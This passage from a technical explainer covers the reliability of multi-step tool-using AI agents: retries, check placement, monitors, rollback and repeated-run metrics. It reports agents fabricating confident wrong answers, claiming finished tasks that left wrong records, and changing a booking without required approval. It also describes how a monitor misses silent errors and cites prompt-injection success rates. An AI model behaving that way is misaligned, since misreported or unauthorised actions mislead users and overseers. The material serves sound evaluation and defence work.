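of cases, provided the slower reader doesn't struggle with the same invoices as the first.

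*EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two remedies on 600 image-editing requests, and professional retouchers decided which results were usable. A general-purpose editor produced nothing usable for 256 requests. Specialised tools, such as one for removing objects, succeeded on 175 of those. The researchers also had a judge model choose one result per request. Its choice was usable for 45.2% of requests when it chose only from the general editor's results, and for 68.2% when the pool also included results from specialised tools, although the general-only pool contained more samples.

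Better evidence also improves the checker. The judge in that system picked a usable edit 73.6% of the time when it compared the candidates from the images alone, and 81.3% when it also received measurements, close-ups and a map of the changes. A random pick would have been usable 59.3% of the time. The evidence helped most with edits such as sharpening, where a good result differs little from the original. For the invoice agent, a checker could use the amount written out in words as extra evidence.

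### When a retry spoils a right answer

False alarms do little harm in the invoice example with random errors, because a second reading of a correctly read total is usually right too. With a weak model, false alarms can cancel most of the benefit of retrying. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 27.8% of 1,319 questions correctly, and a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying all 540 corrected 58 wrong answers but made 50 right ones wrong, a net gain of 8.

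Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Retrying helps only if the share of flagged answers that are really wrong exceeds

D / (D + R)

Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the threshold was 85.8%. The detector was right about 87.6% of the answers it flagged, just above the threshold. For the text reader with random errors, R is 90% and D is 10%, so the threshold is 10% and even a poor checker would help.

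### Retries with the failed attempt in view

When an agent retries a whole task, the failed attempt usually stays in its context, the text from which the model works. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the possible cost. An attempt consists of T tool calls and succeeds only if they all do. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in later ones, because the earlier failure contaminates the context. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability

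p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ at first, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after a failure

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If the agent clears its context before each retry, every attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. For example, suppose a task takes ten calls, and the error rate per call is 2% with a clean context and 6% when earlier failures remain in it. The chance of success within three attempts is then 99.4% if the agent clears its context and 96.1% if it doesn't.

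Yang assumes that ε₁ is higher, so the conclusion that clean restarts are better depends on evidence for that assumption. Yang uses results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems in one attempt and 81.2% in up to three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would have solved 98.6%. Yang set p₁ to 11.3% to produce the observed 81.2%, so the model's close fit to that figure doesn't test the model.

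Differences in problem difficulty could explain the same results without any contamination. If Verdent could never solve 18.8% of the problems and solved each of the others 93.7% of the time, clean restarts would also give success rates of 76.1% and 81.2%. Yang reports that USEagent, a coding agent that started each retry afresh, improved from 33.2% to only 49.5% over five attempts, well below the predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to correlated difficulty.

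Yang also derives an ideal number of steps per attempt for a fixed budget of calls, but the derivation is wrong. By the model's own formula, fewer steps are always better, because each attempt is more likely to succeed and the budget covers more attempts.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a call that has just failed because of the wording of the failed call in the context, not the error message. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a visual puzzle retried it from the same starting position. They failed the same way in 12 of 18 retries with the history cleared, 16 of 18 with it kept, and 15 of 18 when the agent wrote a structured account of what had gone wrong. With so few retries, those differences could be chance.

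None of 24 written accounts from an earlier round contained a different plan, which may explain why the accounts helped so little. In all 24, the failure was put down to execution or missing information, and 15 included instructions for the agent to continue with the failed plan. Clearing the context removes a bad example but doesn't give the agent a better plan.

The evidence for starting afresh is stronger in image editing. Xu and colleagues compared two methods with a limit of four images per request. One kept editing its latest result, and the other always returned to the original. Retouchers preferred returning to the original in 102 cases and editing the latest result in 28, with 14 ties. Returning to the original avoids carrying errors from one edit into the next.

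### Repairing only the failed call

An agent can also keep a failed call out of its main context and repair it separately. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with layered execution. A small neural network assigns each tool to a layer, and each tool can use only results from earlier layers. The language model is given only the current layer's tools.

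Before each call, software checks that the required inputs are present and have the right type. If the call fails this check or causes an error when it runs, the software first tries simple fixes, such as deleting an unexpected input, and then asks a language model to correct the call. The software allows five repairs per run, and none of them appear in the main context.

With this system, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.5% of the solvable tasks in a benchmark of software tools, compared with 12.2% using a search method that tries branches and backtracks. Success fell noticeably when the researchers removed either the layers or the repairs. The search method solved 47.1% with a model trained for tool use, but the system used 70% to 85% fewer tokens than that combination.

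Zhe and colleagues note that local repair may work poorly when an earlier decision has to change. The input check tests only the form of a call, so it would let the misread total through.

### Where to put the checks

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder errors become to find as later steps transform them. Their pipeline used four language-model agents to write financial reports. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned them into prose, and a Reviewer checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings.

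After the first stage, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tried to detect the errors at every stage, using GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims without any sources and a program to compare the numbers with reference figures.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by comparison |
|---|---|---|
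| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The biggest drop came at the first handoff, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones. Some of the later decline may be harmless, because agents sometimes leave a wrong figure out of the final text, which leaves less to detect.

Singh and Pawar describe the process as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. At each of the three handoffs, a check misses it with probability s₁, s₂ or s₃. The chance that it escapes every check is

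s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

In a second experiment, the comparison program checked the text at every handoff and passed corrections on. It detected 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend adding a check at the first handoff, then one at the second, and leaving out the third if resources are limited.

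Checking early makes sense, but these percentages exaggerate how much less effective the later checks are. They appear to be based on all 346 errors, including those the agents had already removed. Only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the Writer's text, and the third check found roughly 43% of those remaining errors.

The checks also tended to miss the same errors. About 23% of errors escaped all three, more than twice the 10.6% that the model predicts. Repeating the same check at different points is therefore less useful than the model implies.

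Repeating a check can still help by enforcing a correction. After the first check, 70.2% of the wrong figures remained in the Analyst's text, even though the program had flagged most of them. Agents often fail to act on evidence against an error, as in the 95 failed runs discussed earlier. After the second check, 24.6% of the wrong figures remained, compared with 65.9% at the same point without checks.

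With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of the wrong figures remained in the final reports, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. This comparison is unfair to the final check, which could only record errors, not correct them. In the first experiment, comparing the Reviewer's text with the reference figures still detected 67.1% of its errors. A final check that could stop a report could therefore have blocked many of these errors.

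Only 1 of the program's 266 interventions was a false alarm, but the program had the correct figures to compare with, which a working system would have to look up. The reports also became less coherent, scoring 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 with only a final check. In about a third of the cases where the program caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one.

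For the invoice agent, the best place for a check is immediately after the text reader. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for how much to spend there. Upgrading to a stronger check is worthwhile if the extra cost is at most

λ(1 − g)μ(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

where λ is the cost of an error, g is the chance that the next step makes a new error of its own, μ is the chance that its input is wrong, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of wrong inputs that the weaker and stronger checks catch.

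If a wrong payment costs 660 dollars, the text reader is wrong 10% of the time and the calculator fails 1% of the time, then raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% is worth

660 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 9.80 dollars

per invoice. The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms, which would lower that amount.

### A monitor for tool faults

Kaynar and colleagues tested a more complete system of checks on agents that worked with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran 30 tasks with nine kinds of tool fault on four models, for 2,100 runs in total. Of these runs, 6% to 26% ended in a confident wrong answer, which they call fabrication.

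The worst fault was truncated data, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of cases. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. By contrast, when the system refused access to a file, the agent admitted failure in 78.1% of runs.

The researchers then added a monitor, a stronger model that watched each run after an error had appeared and could advise the agent. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code recalculated sums, averages and counts and checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool output. A language model checked only whether the agent had answered the right question. If an answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

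| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the language-model check of the answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The instruction achieved more than half of the monitor's reduction in fabrication with almost no overhead, but it didn't help agents solve more tasks. The monitor did help them solve more, although some of that gain may come from having a stronger model give advice. It required an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps.

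The researchers moved most of the final check into code because an early version of the monitor, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. Even with the final version, Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, while its fabrications fell by 6.9.

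The monitor was least effective on truncated data, where it was most needed, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error message appeared. A sum over half the rows also passes the code checks, since it matches the data the agent received. To detect the missing rows, the monitor would have needed outside evidence, such as the table's expected row count.

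### Checks between image edits

Image editors can check each intermediate result before the next edit builds on it. *Beyond Simple Edits* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes X-Planner, which breaks a complicated request into simple edits. A vision-language model scores each edited image from 0 to 4 for how well it follows the instruction. If the score is below 3, the system repeats the edit with a different random seed.

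With GPT-4o as the checker, the finished images' score for following the request rose from 70.6% with no retries to 71.1% with at most one retry per edit and 73.1% with at most four. Using InternVL2.5 as the checker gave similar gains. With GPT-4o and at most four retries, the score for preserving the original image also rose, from 57.4% to 59.4%.

A later edit can also undo an earlier one even though both pass their own checks. In an example from EditAgent, a user asked for frosted glass and then for more daylight, and the second edit made the glass clear again. After each request in a series, EditAgent therefore compares the current image with the original and earlier results to check whether each earlier request is still met. If it finds a clear violation, it tries one repair and keeps the result only if it passes the usual check.

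Together, this history check, planning, analysis and retries raised the score after three requests from 47.6 to 49.4 out of 100. Xu and colleagues did not measure the effect of the history check separately. Adding specialised tools, side-by-side comparison and the extra evidence raised the score to 55.5. The full system took about ten times as long as the editor alone.

Similarly, an invoice agent could check that the amount, currency and supplier still match the invoice after it converts the total and subtracts a credit.

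### When rollback is no longer possible

An image agent can restore an earlier picture after a bad step, as AgenticIR does with mixed benefits, but an invoice agent can't undo a payment that way. *Cordon* (2026), a design for tool-using agents, therefore allows true rollback only for local data, such as files the agent controls. It holds back external effects until a validation step approves them. Once those effects have left the system, Cordon can only record them or try to compensate for them.

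Compensation is a new action that counteracts an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, an older database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation to undo it. How well this works depends on the action. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), an agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel booking for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email. If an agent underpaid the supplier by 660 dollars, it can send a second payment. If it had overpaid, it would depend on the supplier to return the money.

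*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensation can also fail and may not reverse every consequence. It also explains why even a loud error can be ambiguous. If the payment system times out, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. In the second case, a retry could pay the supplier twice.

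The usual protection against duplicate payments is to give each payment a unique identifier, so that the payment system can recognise and ignore a repeated request. The payment system has to support this, so the agent can't create the same protection just by keeping its own record. A clean restart makes a duplicate payment more likely if it erases the agent's record of having sent the first one, so that record should stay outside the context that the agent clears.

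*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and storing information over time, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It lists duplicated side effects after a restart as a known failure.

The timing of a check therefore matters most around the payment step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a complete plan before it runs, checks on each action just before it runs, and checks on the record afterwards. Only the first two can prevent an irreversible effect. Checking the invoice agent's plan would show that it ends with a payment, but the plan doesn't yet contain the misread total. The agent therefore needs another check after the amount is known and before the payment is approved.

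## How should the reliability of a sequential tool system be measured and judged?

Testing the text reader, the rate service and the calculator separately doesn't show how often the invoice agent pays the right amount. The product rule gives 86.4%, but this estimate assumes that errors are independent, the agent corrects none of them, and each tool gets the same mix of inputs as in its own test.

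Systems that handle the parts of a task well often fail at the whole task. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which compares the findings of 27 papers on 19 benchmarks, lists this as a recurring pattern. For example, models choose and fill in single tool calls well but do much worse when they have to keep track of changes over several turns. In TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 met all the constraints in only 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual constraints far more often. The best later system, which added external checking programs, reached about 65%.

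The review also argues that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents rarely recover from early errors. But the product rule already assumes no recovery, so a lack of recovery can't explain the faster fall.

### One success or many

A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing one test. Even with its 86.4% success rate, the invoice agent would pay 20 randomly chosen invoices correctly in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a developer needs about 300 runs without a failure.

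Researchers use two measures for repeated runs of the same task. If each run succeeds independently with probability θ, then

pass@k = P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^k = P(success in all k runs) = θᵏ

A benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task.

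| Agent | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

A developer can find the four tasks that agent A fails and give them to a person. Agent B may fail on any task, but retries will help if a checker can recognise a good result. Without a checker, success in at least one of three runs is of little use. For payments, it is the wrong measure even with a checker, because the first run has already sent the money.

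Published figures for success in all k runs also depend on how they are estimated. If an agent solves a task in 19 of 20 runs, that task adds nothing to a strict count of tasks solved all 20 times. Some papers instead raise the observed success rate to the power of k, which gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%. This distinguishes better between weak models but overstates reliability on average.

### Working backwards from a target

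An error budget starts with the end-to-end success rate a developer wants and works back to the error rate each step can have. If n independent steps must all succeed with probability S and the agent can't recover, each step needs a reliability of

p = S^(1/n)

To succeed 99% of the time over 20 steps, a pipeline needs each step to be about 99.95% reliable (0.99^(1/20)), which allows roughly one error in 2,000 calls. If each step were 99% reliable, the pipeline would succeed only 81.8% of the time.

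Catching errors relaxes the requirement. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step uses them, the error rate each step can have is

ε = (1 − S^(1/n)) / (1 − c)

| Errors caught and repaired | Error rate allowed per step | Step reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 99.90% |
| 80% | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 90% | 0.50% | 99.50% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

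This counts only errors that the agent repairs. An agent that stops to ask a person avoids a wrong payment but hasn't finished the task, so a developer may want separate budgets for wrong results and unfinished runs. The type of error matters too. An agent that repairs every loud error but no silent ones can have silent errors in at most 0.05% of steps.

The steps can have different error rates, as long as the rates add up to about 1%. If the text reader accounts for half of that, the other 19 steps can each fail only about once in 3,800 calls. The invoice agent is far from this target because its rate service alone fails 3% of the time.

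An error budget is more useful for designing a system than for proving its reliability. Confirming that a single step is 99.95% reliable would take about 6,000 test calls without an error, compared with 300 complete runs to confirm the 99% target directly.

### The same 507 tasks, 20 times each

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these repeated-run tests. It gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times in ThinkingBox, Microsoft's simulated workplace for agents. A simulated customer answers the agent's questions, and every run starts from a fresh copy of the company's records.

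Software then compares the final database with the correct one. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains why with the example of an agent that tells a traveller it has requested a quiet room when that field in the booking is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass that run. The database check accepts any sequence of calls that leaves the right records, and rejects missing, wrong or extra changes. In 30 tasks, a judge model also answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's final message.

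The table shows how many of the 507 tasks each model never, sometimes or always solved. The last row is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that Microsoft trained by reinforcement learning on other tasks, with rewards based on the same kind of check.

| Model | Average success | Never | Sometimes | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
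| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 60.8% | 61 | 339 | 107 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never solved, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3. Retries with a good checker would so help Kimi-K3 much more, while GPT-6 Astra is easier to use unattended once a developer knows which tasks not to give it. Training made Qwen3.8-27B more consistent but didn't widen the range of tasks it could solve. The number of tasks it solved every time rose by 69, while the number it solved at least once fell by seven.

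About two thirds of the failed runs by 12 models looked complete, according to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. In those runs, the agent had changed some record, received no error from its last tool call and reported that it was done. The database had a wrong value in 77.6% of all failed runs and an unrequested change in 43.3%. In one task, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B moved a traveller to a different room in 15 of 20 runs, although the hotel's policy required a manager's approval first.

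Many failures also began with a problem the agent could have noticed. Li and colleagues classified the main problem in an average of 79.9% of each model's failed runs as a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search from which the agent did not recover. The classification describes what appears in the log and doesn't prove what caused the failure.

Consistency also affects cost. Microsoft divided the cost of all 10,140 runs by the number of tasks a model solved every time. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than GPT-6 Astra ($9.76 versus $7.45 per task), although it cost less per single success ($0.13 versus $0.29).

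The tasks are artificial and the simulated customers are cooperative, so success rates with real customers could be lower. But most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort with at most 4,096 tokens per reply, which may have lowered some models' success rates.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Repeated success is only one aspect of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures:

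- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much of an agent's accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data format or a rewording of the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

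They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and each model attempted every task five times. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes or five failures out of five score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

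Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They improved much less in consistency and in telling their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, the same kind of error the invoice agent made.

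The study's public results page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports the same pattern. It recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent, and repeat the tests regularly in case performance has dropped.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers combined their measures. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide rare disasters. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum for most models. One was resistance to tool faults, but the injected faults were mostly obvious ones, such as timeouts and error responses, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle silent errors.

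Benchmark errors can also make an agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly looks overconfident. Flawed tests can also make agents look better than they are. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a re-analysis of a coding benchmark in which one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after researchers corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests.

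### Scoring the diagnosis as well as the result

An agent can finish a task without understanding what went wrong. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests this understanding with 10,626 cases in which a plan already contains an error. The agent receives the plan and the tool results so far, and has to write a diagnosis and a corrected plan. The cases cover 14 types of error, including a missing dependency between steps, a wrong input, a timeout and a redundant call. In the easier cases, the error is in the latest round of calls, while in the harder ones it has spread to later rounds or occurs alongside other errors.

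A judge model scores most of the 15 criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. The criteria for the diagnosis include whether the agent identifies the root cause, not just a symptom, and the later steps that the error affected. If the invoice agent noticed a wrong dollar amount, a good diagnosis would name the text reader as the source and the multiplication as affected, and would not implicate the exchange rate.

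For the recovery, the judge checks whether the new plan changes only what it must and also repairs connected steps. Software then runs the plan and calculates its efficiency as

S × min(1, G/T)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, G is the smallest number of rounds the task requires, and T is the number the agent took. An agent that takes eight rounds for a four-round task scores 0.5.

| Model | Process score, easier cases | Tasks completed | Process score, harder cases | Tasks completed |
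|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 92.2% | 44.7 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 92.6% | 59.2 | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 94.8% | 66.9 | 94.1% |

The models have similar completion rates but different process scores. Part of that difference comes from efficiency, which affects cost more than correctness. Guan and colleagues broke down the results by error type for two models, and both models were worst at diagnosing redundant calls, which cause no visible failure. The tools were simulated. The judge gave exactly the same score as human reviewers about 81% of the time.

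### What a developer should record

End-to-end tests show how often a pipeline fails but not which tool to fix. The abstract of *AgentRx* (2026), a Microsoft project on diagnosing agent failures, gives noisy tool outputs as one reason such failures are hard to locate. A developer therefore needs a log of every tool call's input and output, and should calculate at least four things from it.

| Measure | How to obtain it | For the invoice agent |
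|---|---|---|
| Each tool's accuracy inside the pipeline | Check a random sample of its logged inputs and outputs | Accuracy on the scans the reader actually receives, with crisp and faint ones separate |
| Silent error rate | Check a sample of calls that reported success | Wrong totals among normal-looking readings |
| Recovery rate | Find runs with a known error and count those that still end correctly | Misread totals that the agent corrects before it pays |
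| Effect of changing one tool | Run the same tasks several times with the old and new versions | Correct payments before and after an update to the reader |

Estimating a tool's error rate precisely takes a fairly large sample. If a developer checks 200 readings and finds 8 wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. To measure the recovery rate, the developer has to examine successful runs as well as failed ones. Planting errors makes this easier because the developer knows where they all are. Before changing a tool, a developer can use the substitution test to see how much a perfect version would help.

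A useful report would also give the number of runs per task, the model and tool versions, and how many tasks the agent solved every time, sometimes and never. It should include the size of the errors too, because an agent that is often off by 70 cents may be preferable to one that is occasionally off by 660 dollars.

### When someone corrupts a tool on purpose

A deliberately corrupted result travels through a pipeline the same way an accidental one does. If someone alters an invoice so that the text reader returns a different bank account number, the planner passes that number on just as it would a misread one. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, lists cascading failures among its top risks for agents, a term that fits both cases because it describes how damage spreads, whatever the cause.

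Past accidental errors are a reasonable guide to how often future ones will occur, and errors in unrelated tools are often roughly independent. Neither assumption is safe with an attacker, who can choose the most expensive invoice, corrupt two sources so that they agree, and keep trying until something passes the checker. A checker that catches 80% of random misreadings might catch none of the attacker's. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a test in which hidden instructions in outside content misled a GPT-4 agent about 24% of the time, and about 47% of the time when the researchers strengthened the wording. Because the failure rate depended on the attacker's effort, no single figure could go into an error budget.

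Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks from their study, and ThinkingBox tests ordinary business tasks, so good scores on either are not evidence of security. Against an attacker, it makes more sense to limit the worst possible outcome, for example by letting the agent pay only accounts that a person has already approved.

### Will stronger models remove the problem?

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. One objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that.

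There is good evidence that stronger models help. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, and according to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, METR attributes this mainly to better reliability and error recovery. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 5 solved 241. This is compatible with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found. They tried to measure consistency separately from accuracy, while success in all 20 runs rises with both.

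Newer models aren't always more reliable, however. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average than Opus 5, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was the same for both, fewer than half of the 507. People are also likely to give better models longer tasks, which can cancel out the gain in reliability per step.

These results also mostly concern the planner's own mistakes, since the tools in ThinkingBox work correctly. A stronger planner can make up for a bad text reader only if it has another source of information, such as the scan itself.
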